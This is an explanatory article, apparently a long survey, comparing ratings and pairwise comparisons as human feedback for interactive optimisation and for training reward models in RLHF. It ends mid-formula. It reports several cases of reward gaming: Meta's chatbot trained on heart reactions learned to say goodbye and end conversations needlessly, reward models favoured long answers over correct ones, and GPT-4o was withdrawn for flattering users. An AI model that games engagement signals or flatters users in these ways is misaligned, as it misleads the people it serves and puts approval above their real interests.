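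This can happen if later summaries are consistently but only slightly better than earlier ones. A user might rate nearly all of them "Good" or "Fair", so the ratings hardly change. A model that learns only from their order could still infer large gaps, because the user consistently prefers the later summaries. An evaluator who wants to know how much users' opinions improved should therefore prefer the ratings, though users may also have become more generous during the session.

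Ou and colleagues also measured the summaries directly. The summaries became shorter over the session, as the instructions asked, but their word overlap with a human-written summary did not change significantly. The team reports that the hybrid did better on length than pairs and forced ranking. But if the signs in the table mean the same for length as for ratings, those two screens produced summaries about 0.9 words shorter than the hybrid's, a difference too small to matter either way.

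### Different screens, different optimisers

Each type of screen needed its own optimiser. The rating screens used a version of expected improvement, the pair screen used EUBO, and the ranking screens used an extension of EUBO that the team wrote. All three optimisers beat random search on four mathematical test functions, but this doesn't show that they worked equally well. A difference in results between a slider and a pair could therefore come from the optimiser.

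The three ranking screens are easier to compare because they shared an optimiser, which learned from the order of the outputs and apparently did not use the distances between levels. The experiment therefore tested whether labelled levels help people give better rankings, but not whether an optimiser can learn more from the distances, which is the more obvious reason to collect them.

Short sessions also limited what any optimiser could achieve. Sessions typically lasted about seven rounds per article, and the optimiser chose the outputs only in the three or so rounds after the first four. Longer sessions might show a clearer difference between the screens, or they might tire out the people who have to rank four summaries each round.

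### Satisfaction

After each article or photo, participants answered four questions about the result, such as whether it matched their expectations and whether the AI had improved it in response to their feedback. The team combined the answers into a satisfaction score from 0 to 100. These are the averages implied by the statistical model:

| Screen | Summaries | Photos |
|---|---|---|
| Pair | 69 | 58 |
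| Several sliders | 56 | 61 |
| Forced ranking | 58 | 62 |
| Ranking with ties | 59 | 64 |
| Hybrid | 65 | 60 |

Satisfaction did not follow utility. For summaries, pair users were the most satisfied although their inferred utility fell. The hybrid was significantly ahead of several sliders (p = 0.024) but not significantly different from pairs (p = 0.23). For photos, the hybrid had the highest ratings at the end of the session, but its users were no more satisfied than the others. They did feel they had given clearer feedback, with an average score of 83 out of 100, compared with 69 for pair users.

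Ou and colleagues write that people were more satisfied with screens showing several outputs than with screens showing pairs, but the evidence for summaries is contradictory. The text gives average satisfaction as 64 for pairs and 74 for ranking with ties, but the table implies 69 and 59, which reverses the order. The team has published the data, but until someone reanalyses it, satisfaction with summaries is a weak basis for choosing either screen.

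The team advises avoiding single sliders for repeated judgments, using pairs when speed matters, and using the hybrid when the system can ask only a few questions. The advice about pairs has the best support because the differences in time were large. The case for the hybrid is mainly that people using it rarely answered "I don't know" and, for photos, felt that their feedback was clear. The evidence that it leads to better outputs is much weaker.

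### Experienced users are harder to please

Satisfaction also depends on who is judging. Ou, Mayer and Butz examined this in *The Impact of Expertise in the Loop for Exploring Machine Rationality* (2023), using the hybrid screen for summaries, photos and simplified 3D models. They kept 60 of 91 participants, 20 for each task, and split each group into novice, intermediate and experienced thirds.

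The thirds rank participants relative to one another, so those labeled "experienced" were not always experts. In the 3D group, 12 of the 20 participants had no work experience in the field and the other eight had less than a year. Nobody described themselves as an expert.

More experienced participants were less satisfied with the final result (p = 0.001), although automatic measures showed few differences in quality, except that experienced participants preserved the surface of 3D models slightly better (p = 0.046). With only six or seven people in each third, the study could easily have missed other differences. Experienced participants also went through more rounds when they adjusted photos, but not significantly more on the other two tasks.

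The researchers use the economist Herbert Simon's idea of "satisficing", or stopping a search once a result is good enough, to explain the lower satisfaction. Novices may stop at that point, while people who know the field notice more flaws and keep looking. If so, a low satisfaction score does not necessarily mean that the system served the user badly.

Ou reports that ratings from the labelled levels rose over the rounds and did not differ significantly between novices and experienced participants. The inferred utility did not rise significantly, but it was 0.03 higher for experienced participants than for novices (p = 0.042). Ou takes this difference as a sign that experienced participants gave more consistent rankings. But the participants' utilities come from separate fits, so a gap this small could also be a difference in scale.

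Experts do not always rate consistently. In another study in the thesis, two professional 3D artists used a similar system in their daily work. They rated four simplified versions of a model at a time, and the software turned the ratings into comparisons. One artist rated two identical models of a head 4 and 1 in the same round, and later admitted to always giving one model in each round a terrible rating. The other gave a wheel the top rating without noticing that its back was broken, because the screen showed it from the front.

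Turning ratings into comparisons removes differences in how people use the scale, but it cannot correct mistakes like these. The software would have recorded a preference for one of two identical heads. In a follow-up laboratory study with more participants, ratings did not generally improve over the rounds, and neither did the degree of simplification.

### Searching for a known target

If researchers know the right answer, they can evaluate the results without relying on the feedback signal itself. In *A Bayesian Interactive Optimization Approach to Procedural Animation Design*, Brochu, Brochu and de Freitas (2010) showed people a short animation of smoke and asked them to find the four settings that had produced it. Users stopped when they thought they were close enough. The error is the distance between the settings they chose and the true ones.

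| Screen | Sessions | Rounds | Animations viewed | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rating from 0 to 1 | 20 | 28.4 | 28.4 | 0.31 |
| Pair | 20 | 8.5 | 14.4 | 0.36 |
| Gallery of four | 30 | 7.6 | 24.9 | 0.22 |

The pair screen needed half as many animations as the ratings. It showed fewer than two new animations per round because the current favourite often stayed on the screen. The gallery needed nearly as many animations as the ratings but had the lowest error. It resembles the hybrid in Ou and colleagues' classification because it collects ratings of how close each animation is to the target and treats them as preferences.

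Brochu and colleagues conclude that ratings did worse than pairs in both accuracy and the number of animations viewed. Users who gave ratings did view more animations, but their error was slightly lower. The difference of 0.05 is about half its standard error, so the experiment shows no clear difference in accuracy. Error also depends on when people give up, and users who gave ratings continued for more than three times as many rounds.

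### Training simulated robots

Ratings did better in an experiment in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* (White, Wu and colleagues, 2023). Twenty people trained simulated robots to run, swim or do a backflip by judging video clips of one to two seconds. In random order, each person spent 30 minutes rating single clips as good or bad and 30 minutes picking the better of two clips. Because everyone used both methods, differences between people matter less than in the six-screen study.

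People gave about 14 ratings per minute but only 8.7 comparisons. In the running task, where two clips often looked very similar, a comparison took more than twice as long as a rating. People also found comparing more demanding and more discouraging, though they liked the two methods equally.

By contrast, comparing was faster in the experiments by Shah and colleagues described earlier. People there had to estimate a number, such as an age or a distance, while here they only had to choose between two labels. Each comparison here also required watching two clips. Per clip, comparing was slightly faster, at about 17 clips per minute. But a good-or-bad rating and a comparison without ties each provide at most one bit of information, so ratings could provide more information in the same time if people gave them as accurately as comparisons.

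To learn from the ratings, the software predicts a score for each clip and sets the boundary between "bad" and "good" so that the share of clips above it matches the share the user called good. If a lenient user approves 70% of the clips, the 70% with the highest predicted scores count as good. This adjusts for lenient and strict users, so they don't have to agree on what "good" means.

Ratings worked about as well as comparisons or better for running and swimming, as measured by the simulator's own score, which didn't depend on the feedback. White and colleagues also show that ratings were consistently ahead among the three best-performing users in each task, but selecting users by their results makes that comparison less reliable. The backflip had no suitable score, so the researchers watched the videos themselves and preferred the backflip trained on ratings.

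A finer scale might have helped. In a separate test on the running task, one of the researchers gave ratings on scales of two to eight levels, and training worked better with three to seven levels than with two or eight. Each scale was tested in only three runs, all with the same rater, so the best number of levels for other people is uncertain.

Comparisons can also cover more than two clips. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) tested an interface for comparing groups of robot behaviours. Ten people with experience in reinforcement learning gave feedback for 21 minutes on this interface and 21 minutes on an ordinary pairwise one. The group interface produced the better robot in seven of ten sessions, but participants found pairs easier to use. If the two interfaces were equally good, the group interface would still produce the better robot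 in at least seven of ten sessions 17% of the time by chance.

Another option is to keep the pair of outputs but replace the choice with a slider between them. *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021) compared the slider with a choice that allowed ties, in two studies with 18 and 14 participants. People taught a robot how they wanted it to serve a drink, including which drink to bring and how fast to move. The slider led to better predictions of their held-out answers, whether the system chose its questions at random or to be informative. The slider records how strongly someone prefers one output to the other, not how good either is, so this result favours graded comparisons over plain ones but doesn't show how direct ratings would have done.

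## What difference does the choice make when a language model is trained on it?

A chatbot trained with RLHF learns from a reward model's scores, so the choice between ratings and comparisons affects the chatbot by changing what the reward model learns.

### Two losses

Both kinds of reward model usually have the same design, a language model with an extra layer that turns a prompt x and an answer y into a single score, r(x, y). They differ in the loss, the penalty that training tries to reduce. A regression model learns from ratings. If people gave the answer a rating of s, its loss is

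(r(x, y) − s)²

A Bradley-Terry model learns from comparisons. If people preferred answer y₁ to answer y₂, its loss is

ln(1 + e^(r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁)))

Regression loss is lowest when the model's scores match the ratings, or their average if people disagree. Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores, and it falls as the preferred answer's score moves further above the other's. Suppose annotators rate two answers 4 and 3 on a scale from 0 to 4, and prefer the first. The table shows the total loss for four pairs of scores that a model might give these answers.

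| Scores | Regression loss | Bradley-Terry loss |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 3 | 0 | 0.31 |
| 2 and 1 | 8 | 0.31 |
| 3.4 and 3.6 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| −10 and −14 | 485 | 0.02 |

Regression barely penalises the scores in the third row, even though they rank the answers in the wrong order. Bradley-Terry penalises them most and favours the scores in the last row, which are far from the rating scale. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore advises developers to judge a Bradley-Terry reward model by its accuracy on new comparisons, its calibration and the behaviour it produces in training, and not to read its raw score as an absolute utility.

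### A test on matched data

For years it was hard to tell whether ratings or comparisons worked better, because they came from different datasets. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) collected both for the same prompts and answers and ran what they describe as the first head-to-head test on matched data. Annotators saw a prompt with two answers and rated each on five-point scales for helpfulness and four other qualities. They then chose the better answer and marked it as slightly better, better or much better. They could not declare a tie, but they could reject both as invalid.

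Three to five people judged each pair. The team kept the three most similar preferences, averaged them, and dropped pairs where those three still differed widely or averaged to no preference. This left 7,118 pairs. Agreement between annotators, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.49 to 0.88. Much of that rise comes from removing the disagreements, but the reward models did learn from unusually clean labels.

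All the models started from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open language model from Meta. The team tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts that each come with a better and a worse answer. A model's score is how often it ranks the better answer higher, averaged over four categories.

| Training | RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Regression on all five ratings | 92.4 |
| Regression on helpfulness only | 93.0 |
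| Bradley-Terry, ignoring preference strength | 91.5 |
| Bradley-Terry with margins | 91.5 |
| Bradley-Terry with the loss scaled by strength | 92.7 |
| Regression on helpfulness, then scaled Bradley-Terry | 93.7 |
| The same, with extrapolated weights | 94.1 |

The best regression model and the best Bradley-Terry model trained from scratch differ by 0.3 points, or about nine prompts if all prompts counted equally. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format of the data matters little as long as training uses all the information in it, including preference strength.

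The best result came from using both signals. The team trained a model on helpfulness ratings and then on comparisons. Using the plain loss or margins in the second stage brought no improvement over regression alone, so extra training alone does not explain the gain. The team then took the change in the network's weights during the second stage and moved the weights further in the same direction. The resulting model scored 94.1 and ranked first among more than 140 on the public leaderboard in October 2024. The team tried nearly 30 sizes for this last step, so some of the 0.4 points it added may be luck.

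The study compares two kinds of label more than two ways of judging, because the same annotators rated the answers with both in view and then gave their preferences. The difference between two answers' helpfulness ratings correlated at 0.90 with the strength of the preference. The match was much weaker in the study by Bansal and colleagues, where separate groups rated and compared the answers and the results disagreed on about 60% of pairs. The comparisons still added detail, since annotators consistently preferred one answer 45.5% of the time when two answers had the same helpfulness rating.

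The training algorithm mattered much more than the choice of loss. Wang and colleagues trained chatbots and tested them on Arena Hard, where an AI judge compares their answers with those of a reference model. The starting model scored 55.7, and models trained with three versions of DPO scored between 52.6 and 52.9. A model trained with REINFORCE, an algorithm that generates new answers and learns from a reward model's scores for them, reached 85.0 when it used the reward model that had scored 94.1. Its answers were 27% longer than the starting model's, and AI judges tend to favor longer answers. But it also improved by nearly 20 points on another benchmark that corrects for length.

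### What reward models do now

RewardBench has since stopped being a useful test. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), from the same group at NVIDIA, notes that the best models score above 95% on it and that some of its questions reveal the answer. For example, correct and incorrect solutions to mathematics problems format their final answers differently. On RM-Bench, a harder test in which the worse answer may contain a single wrong word, the model that had scored 94.1 on RewardBench scored only 70.7.

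For the new dataset, annotators made graded comparisons of 40,476 pairs, and the team kept the scaled Bradley-Terry loss. The best model trained this way scored 82.4 on RM-Bench. The team also trained a generative reward model, which writes a critique before giving a score. It scored 84.2 but needed more than 100 times as much computation per judgment. It also started from a different language model, so the gain may not come entirely from the critique.

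A later NVIDIA project, *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), returned to judging one answer at a time, using yes-or-no judgments on named criteria, such as whether the information is accurate or the code is readable. The team argue that people reviewing a restaurant usually describe it instead of comparing it with another, and that annotators disagree about what separates a 3 from a 4. A language model extracted the judgments from comments that people had written about each answer. The team kept a criterion only if all the annotators had mentioned something similar, which reduced 1.2 million judgments to about 100,000. When three volunteers checked the extracted judgments, the majority agreed with them 88.9% of the time.

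Reward models trained this way beat Bradley-Terry models trained on matched data and reached 86.2 on RM-Bench. A developer can also choose the criterion when using the model, whereas an ordinary Bradley-Terry score combines every reason annotators had for their choices. These yes-or-no judgments are ratings on a two-point scale, so the result shows that ratings can work as well as comparisons if the question is narrow enough.

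Some current systems produce both ratings and comparisons. The reward model for *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reads two answers, reasons about their strengths and weaknesses, and gives each a helpfulness score from 1 to 5. It then scores how the two compare on a scale from 1 to 6. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses the same kind of model to compare every pair of answers the chatbot generates for a prompt, which would mean 28 comparisons for eight answers.

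*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) finds that single-score reward models still do better than generative ones at 7 to 8 billion parameters, but that generative ones improve more with size. Higher accuracy on a fixed test does not guarantee that a reward model will be better for training a language model. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), training raised a generative reward model's accuracy at judging stories from 60.0% to 83.2%. But when the researchers used the original and improved versions to train a small language model, the improved version's advantage did not last to the end of training.

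### When the right order is enough

For some purposes, a reward model only needs to rank the answers correctly. Suppose a chatbot writes several answers to a prompt and shows the user the one with the highest score. Squaring positive scores, or applying any other function that always increases, would not change which answer the user sees. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, therefore argue that Bradley-Terry is reasonable but not necessary, because it also involves predicting the exact probability of each preference, which is harder.

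They propose splitting up the pairs instead. Each answer is labeled "won" or "lost", and an ordinary classifier learns to predict the label from the prompt and that answer alone. An answer's score is the logarithm of its predicted odds of winning. For example, if answers A, B and C have Bradley-Terry utilities of 3, 1 and 0, A beats a randomly chosen rival 92% of the time, B 43% and C 16%, so the classifier puts them in the right order.

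The researchers compared the two methods in more than 12,000 runs, using existing reward models in place of human annotators. They added noise to the simulated judgments so that between 5% and 38% were wrong, then measured the quality of the answer each new reward model picked from 500 candidates. Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the judgments were wrong, and the classifier did better when the judgments were noisier.

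Two annotators who each make independent errors 10% of the time would agree on 82% of pairs. Agreement on single judgments of chatbot answers is often lower, which favours the classifier, although filtering as heavily as *HelpSteer2-Preference* did might reverse that advantage. The experiment also used small networks on top of fixed text representations, so the 10% threshold may not apply to a large reward model in which every layer is trained.

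Sun and colleagues also question the practice of comparing only answers to the same prompt. Two answers by one chatbot to the same question are often about equally good, and annotators make more mistakes on close pairs. If annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model and the quality gaps between answers to the same prompt are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, they will pick the better answer about 67% of the time. If pairing answers to different prompts doubles the standard deviation, the figure rises to 78%. The paper proves a general version of this result for symmetric quality distributions with a single peak.

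In the simulations, comparisons across prompts produced better reward models. The gain was largest when answers to the same prompt were similar, and there was no clear harm when they were not. But the simulated annotators already had a score for every answer to every prompt. A person may not know whether a good poem is better than a decent tax answer, and the simulations cannot show how consistently people would make such comparisons.

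### When the gaps matter

Training a chatbot by reinforcement learning usually depends on the size of the scores as well as their order. In the version of REINFORCE that Wang and colleagues used, the chatbot writes four answers to each prompt. The algorithm subtracts the average score of the other three answers from each answer's score, then makes the answer more likely if the difference is positive and less likely if it is negative. The table shows this difference for two reward models that rank the answers identically.

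| Answer | Score, model 1 | Difference | Score, model 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | +2.0 | 10 | +9.0 |
| B | 2 | +0.7 | 2 | −1.7 |
| C | 1 | −0.7 | 1 | −3.0 |
| D | 0 | −2.0 | 0 | −4.3 |

Both reward models would give A the highest score of the four, but in training the first encourages B and the second discourages it. Larger gaps between scores also give a prompt more influence over the chatbot and weaken the effect of the penalty that developers use to keep the chatbot close to its starting point. An algorithm that used only the ranks would not be affected by the size of the gaps, but it would treat trivial and vital improvements the same way.

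Filtering training examples by a fixed threshold is even more demanding, because a score must mean the same thing for every prompt. Regression models come closer to this than Bradley-Terry models. The helpfulness model's scores mostly stay between 0 and 4, and a 3 means "mostly helpful". The Bradley-Terry model that reached 94.1 scored the RewardBench answers from −33.5 to 2.7. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend regression for filtering data. For reinforcement learning, they recommend Bradley-Terry, which was slightly more accurate when its training started from the regression model.

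*Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) instead treats the scores of Bradley-Terry models for images as absolute assessments, suitable for thresholds and filtering. Such a model can score a single image on its own, but if the two images in each training pair always share a prompt, its scores for different prompts are not comparable. Training the classifier of Sun and colleagues on such pairs doesn't solve the problem either, because half the answers to every prompt win, however good or bad they all are.

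### Clicks from ordinary users

Unlike paid annotators, who judge whatever they receive, chatbot users choose whether to give feedback. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 1% to 3% of users give feedback such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that users of Meta's assistant put a heart, or "Love" reaction, on about one message in a thousand.

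A missing heart is usually not a negative rating, since a user who never clicks leaves no heart even on an excellent answer. Hearts are also concentrated in certain kinds of conversation, such as emotional bonding with the chatbot, recommendations and personal writing, and users often give them at the end of a conversation, when the tone is warm. A high rate of hearts can therefore reflect the topic, the user or the timing as much as the quality of the answer.

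Meta chose hearts because they seemed to predict whether people would keep using the assistant. New users whose share of messages with a heart was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. The same difference in thumbs-ups went with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-downs with 7% lower odds. These are correlations, and people who already like the product may both give more positive feedback and return.

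The team trained a classifier on a million messages to predict whether each would receive a heart, and treated messages without one as negative examples. Because hearts were so rare, the team raised their share of the training data to 10%. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the classifier's average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in the rate of hearts when real users tried each version.

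Han and colleagues then trained the chatbot using the classifier, a Bradley-Terry model of helpfulness and a safety model. The last two were based on annotators' comparisons. They kept the weights on helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3 and varied the weight on hearts. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| Weight on hearts | Hearts per million messages | Messages containing "bye" |
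|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 1,000 | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | about 1,097 | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | about 1,280 | 2.8% |

The 28% increase at the higher weight is well beyond chance. The 9.7% increase at the lower weight is less certain. Its margin of error runs from about 1% to 19% if every prompt is treated as independent, and the true range is probably wider because prompts from the same user are not independent.

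The chatbot became more cheerful and learned to say goodbye, because messages with "bye" had been twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart. The version with the higher weight sometimes ended conversations for no reason and repeated its farewell when the user kept typing. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

The classifier here correctly predicted that users would click more, unlike the reward model in Stiennon and colleagues' experiment, which gave high scores to summaries that people had stopped liking. But the extra clicks did not mean that the answers were more useful. The average score from the helpfulness model fell by 4% at the lower weight and 16% at the higher one. These percentages mean little on their own because a Bradley-Terry score has no natural zero, but the second drop was four times as large as the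 first. Safety scores also fell.

The classifier also sometimes penalised justified refusals, since users seldom reward a chatbot for declining a request, and it was poor at telling factual answers from false ones. Han and colleagues recommend using it only alongside separate checks of helpfulness, factuality and safety. They also suggest counting hearts only if an answer is helpful enough, so that the chatbot is not rewarded for unhelpful answers that win hearts.

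### How OpenAI explains the GPT-4o rollback

The best-known case of such a signal going wrong is the flattering version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published soon after, states that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

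A thumbs-up records that an answer pleased the user at that moment. Someone who asks for advice on a risky decision may be grateful for encouragement and regret it a month later, but the thumbs-up stays in the data. OpenAI still considers the signal useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

In its longer account, OpenAI says the update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and more recent data, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. It believes that these changes together, and not the thumbs ratings alone, weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Memory may also have made the flattery worse in some cases. OpenAI has not published an experiment that removes one change at a time, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the effect came from the ratings.

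The evaluations OpenAI used to decide whether to launch a model did not include a test for sycophancy. OpenAI has since added one, and it now treats behaviour problems as grounds for stopping a launch even when user tests look good. It also planned to give long-term satisfaction much more weight, although that is harder to measure than a click. Han and colleagues similarly warn that very long-term signals, such as whether a user stays, are difficult to predict from individual answers.

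### Do comparisons avoid the problem?

Side-by-side comparisons remove one weakness of clicks because the same user judges both answers to the same message, so differences in topic, mood and willingness to click affect both equally. To reward a needless "bye", a user would have to prefer it to a real reply to the same question, which should be less likely than giving it a heart at the end of a pleasant chat.

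If users like agreeable answers, though, both ratings and comparisons will record that preference. OpenAI ran side-by-side tests and still launched the flattering update.

Comparisons can also teach a reward model to favour length and formatting. Wang and colleagues tested this in *HelpSteer3-Preference* with correct and incorrect answers in different styles. Their reward model trained on English data preferred a short correct answer to a short incorrect one 84.6% of the time, but to a long incorrect one only 59.8% of the time. Headings, bold type and lists had a smaller effect.

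A second model, trained with the same loss on comparisons in other languages, fell only from 84.7% to 78.3%, so the bias depends heavily on which comparisons a developer collects and from whom. Starting from ratings does not reliably prevent the bias. On the RM-Bench questions where the incorrect answer had the more elaborate style, the combined model that had scored 94.1 on RewardBench was right only 48.0% of the time, slightly worse than guessing.

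It is hard to tell how much this bias harms the final chatbot. When Wang and colleagues trained chatbots with the two newer reward models, the one trained with the English reward model scored 87.0 on Arena Hard and the other scored 69.8, even though the English reward model was more easily swayed by length. The English reward model's training data may have suited the benchmark's English questions better, and Arena Hard's AI judge may itself favour long, well-formatted answers. Some developers correct for length separately. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* adjusts rewards for length and gives a bonus to short answers that are good enough.

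### Signals from the mouse and the eyes

Since few users click, some researchers try to infer preferences from how people read. Chang and colleagues asked online workers to question chatbots about topics they chose from Wikipedia. In 695 sessions, the workers saw two answers side by side and picked the better one. In another 641, they saw one answer at a time and said whether it was better than the previous one. They also scored answers on a five-point scale. Meanwhile, the software recorded the mouse's position and, about ten times a second, used a webcam to estimate where each person was looking.

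Reward models that used only the text of the side-by-side answers predicted the workers' choices about 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. The answers came from strong chatbots and covered topics the workers knew little about, so there were few obvious errors to distinguish them. People tended to finish the answers they liked, and adding features such as how long they spent on each answer and how far down they read raised accuracy to 64%.

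The 64% accuracy is probably too high because the researchers chose the 50 most useful features using all the data, including the sessions used for testing. Without that selection, accuracy was 61%. Mouse data contributed more than gaze data, especially for long answers, which people have to scroll through. For short answers, people often didn't move the mouse, and gaze was more informative.

The team then used the predicted preferences to train eight small language models with a version of DPO and had GPT-4.1-mini score the results from 1 to 10.

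| Source of the preferences | Average improvement |
|---|---|
| Workers' own choices | 0.11 |
| Prediction from text | 0.12 |
| Prediction from text, mouse and gaze | 0.19 |
| Prediction from text and mouse | 0.35 |

These results don't show that mouse movements reveal more than people's own choices. Each prediction came with a confidence level, which the training method used to give clear preferences more weight. The workers' choices had no confidence levels, so the team trained on them with a different version of DPO. The system had also learned to interpret mouse movements from the workers' choices. The most accurate predictor, which also used gaze, did not produce the best language models, perhaps because the webcam data were noisy.

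In a small check on 30 prompts, human judges agreed that training on text, mouse and gaze had improved one of the models, and that training on text alone had made it worse. But the judges' scores correlated only weakly with one another. The researchers have not yet analysed the five-point scores, so the study does not show whether reading behaviour predicts ratings better or worse than it predicts comparisons.

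Reading behaviour is also ambiguous, because a person may linger over an answer that is interesting or one that is confusing. A chatbot rewarded for attention might therefore learn to write confusing answers. The method only works on answers that someone has read, so each new round of training needs new readers. Chang and colleagues recorded the workers with their consent, and warn that the results might encourage companies to track users' mouse or eye movements without consent.

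## When does it pay to collect both?

Comparisons rank outputs well, and ratings show roughly how good the outputs are. A system that collects both can take the order from the comparisons and the scale from the ratings. The hybrid screen described earlier does this in a single step, and Wang and colleagues got their most accurate reward model by training on both signals. But collecting both takes more of people's time, and the extra time is wasted if the system only needs the order.

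### Putting a ranking on a 0–100 scale

The user in the first example ranked four news summaries A, B, C, D, and Plackett-Luce turned that ranking into utilities of 0.59, 0.23, −0.15 and −0.68. Suppose the user also rates two of the summaries, giving A 80 and D 20. These two are the anchors, and a straight line through them converts any utility into a score out of 100:

score = 80 − 60 × (0.59 − utility) / (0.59 + 0.68)

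The second user in that example gave the same ranking but disliked all four summaries. If this user rates A 30 and D 10, the same method gives a different set of scores.

| Summary | Utility | First user, from anchors | First user's own rating | Second user, from anchors | Second user's own rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (anchor) | 0.59 | 80 | 80 | 30 | 30 |
| B | 0.23 | 63 | 70 | 24 | 25 |
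| C | −0.15 | 45 | 65 | 18 | 12 |
| D (anchor) | −0.68 | 20 | 20 | 10 | 10 |

Two ratings are enough to tell the satisfied user from the dissatisfied one, but the scores between the anchors are less reliable. A single ranking contains no information about spacing, so the spacing comes from the model, and C's score is 20 points too low for the first user as a result.

A third rating, for C, would correct this. Many repeated comparisons would also correct it if the user's choices follow Bradley-Terry with the same noise for every pair. If one unit of utility corresponds to 20 points, the first user would pick A over B 62% of the time, B over C 56% and C over D 90%. The fitted utility gaps would then be 0.5, 0.25 and 2.25, and the line through A and D would give exactly 70 for B and 65 for C.

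Which summaries the user rates also matters. If the first user had rated A and B instead of A and D, the line would have to extend far beyond the anchors to reach D, and it would put D at 45 instead of 20. A five-point error in the rating of B would then move D by 18 points, whereas with A and D as anchors, a five-point error in the rating of D moves B by just over one point.

### One likelihood for both

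Drawing a line through two anchors assumes that their ratings are exact. A joint model instead treats ratings and comparisons as noisy evidence about the same utilities. Fitting it means finding the utilities that maximize the probability of the ratings multiplied by the probability of the comparisons.

Suppose a user rates B 70 and C 75 but picks B over C in nine of ten comparisons. Let the error in each rating have a standard deviation of 10 points, and let one unit of Bradley-Terry utility equal 10 points. The ratings alone put C ahead by 5 points, and the comparisons alone put B ahead by 22. The joint estimate is about 80 for B and 65 for C. Adding the comparisons reverses the order but leaves the midpoint of the two scores at 72.5.

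The idea of collecting both comes from research on image quality. In *Active Sampling for Subjective Image Quality Assessment* (2014), Ye and Doermann combined Thurstone's model of comparisons with a similar model of ratings. In the rating model, a person's label for an image depends on where their noisy impression of it falls among four cut-offs, which separate five labels from "Bad" to "Excellent". After each round, the software chose the ratings and comparisons with the highest expected information.

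They tested the method on 6,000 ratings and 35,700 comparisons of 120 images by online workers, and report that it beat existing tests. They took the "true" scores from their own joint model, fitted to all the data, which may have favoured the method.

Pérez-Ortiz, Mikhailiuk and colleagues (2019), in *From pairwise comparisons and rating to a unified quality scale*, replaced the cut-offs with a straight line:

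utility = a × rating + b

The software estimates a and b together with the utilities. It also estimates c, the noise in a rating relative to the noise in one impression during a comparison. The straight line fitted two real datasets well, except for a few of the most distorted images, where comparisons indicated a bigger loss of quality than ratings did.

The noise ratio c was 1.5 for compressed videos, 1.24 for one collection of still images and 0.8 for another, so neither signal is always more precise, even within image quality. The team suggests estimating c in a small pilot, then using ratings if it is below 1 and comparisons if it is above. That rule doesn't account for how long each judgment takes. By the large-sample calculation described earlier, comparing items of similar quality beats rating them, for the same number of judgments, only if c is above 1.25. But in the team's still-image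 experiments a comparison took 3.4 seconds and a rating 7.7, so for the same total time the threshold falls to about 0.83.

### What mixing adds

Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues also applied the joint model to four of the tasks from Shah and colleagues' experiments, where the right answers are known. The table shows the typical error of the estimated scores.

| Task | Ratings only | Comparisons only | Both |
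|---|---|---|---|
| Distances between cities | 0.258 | 0.304 | 0.189 |
| Ages in photographs | 0.442 | no estimate | 0.388 |
| Pitch of piano notes | 0.602 | 0.316 | 0.334 |
| Spelling mistakes | 0.785 | 0.953 | 0.892 |

The last column uses the data from both groups of workers, so some improvement is unsurprising. But in the last two tasks, the mixture did worse than the better signal alone. Extra data should help on average if the model describes people correctly, so perhaps the assumption of a straight line or of equal noise was wrong for these tasks. When the team simulated experiments with equal time for each method, the less noisy signal alone did best and the mixture usually came second. A designer who doesn't know which signal is noisier can therefore collect both to avoid relying on the noisier one alone.

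A stronger reason to collect both is that ratings can put separate groups of comparisons on a common scale, as they did for the photographs in the ages row. In a further simulation, the team split the comparisons into two unconnected groups and deleted 20% of the ratings. The joint model's error was 0.207, against 0.200 for a fully connected set of comparisons that took about the same time. Similarly, a few ratings per round can connect the rounds of an interactive system even if no output appears twice, as long as the user's rating scale does not drift.

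Later projects reuse this likelihood. *Consolidated Dataset and Metrics for High-Dynamic-Range Image Quality* (2020) uses the same linear relation to merge image datasets, and *LEHA-CVQAD* (2025), a dataset of compressed videos, replaces Thurstone's model with the Bradley-Terry model.

*A Unified Statistical Learning Model for Rankings and Scores* (2022) fits full rankings and scores from the same reviewers on a grant panel, and a reviewer's scores need not match their ranking. But as *Modeling Preferences* (2023) points out, the model cannot handle pairwise comparisons or judges who have seen different sets of items, so it is a poor fit for a system that keeps producing new outputs.

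### A rating as a comparison with a threshold

Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026), in *The Benefits of Diversity*, combine the signals in a different way. Their model, SCoRa, treats a rating as a comparison between the output and an imaginary item whose utility, θ₀, marks the line between favourable and unfavourable. The software learns θ₀ from the data. If outputs b and c have utilities θ_b and θ_c, the probability of a comparison r is proportional to

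f(r) × exp( r (θ_b − θ_c) )

and the probability that output a gets a rating of t is proportional to

g(t) × exp( t (θ_a − θ₀) )

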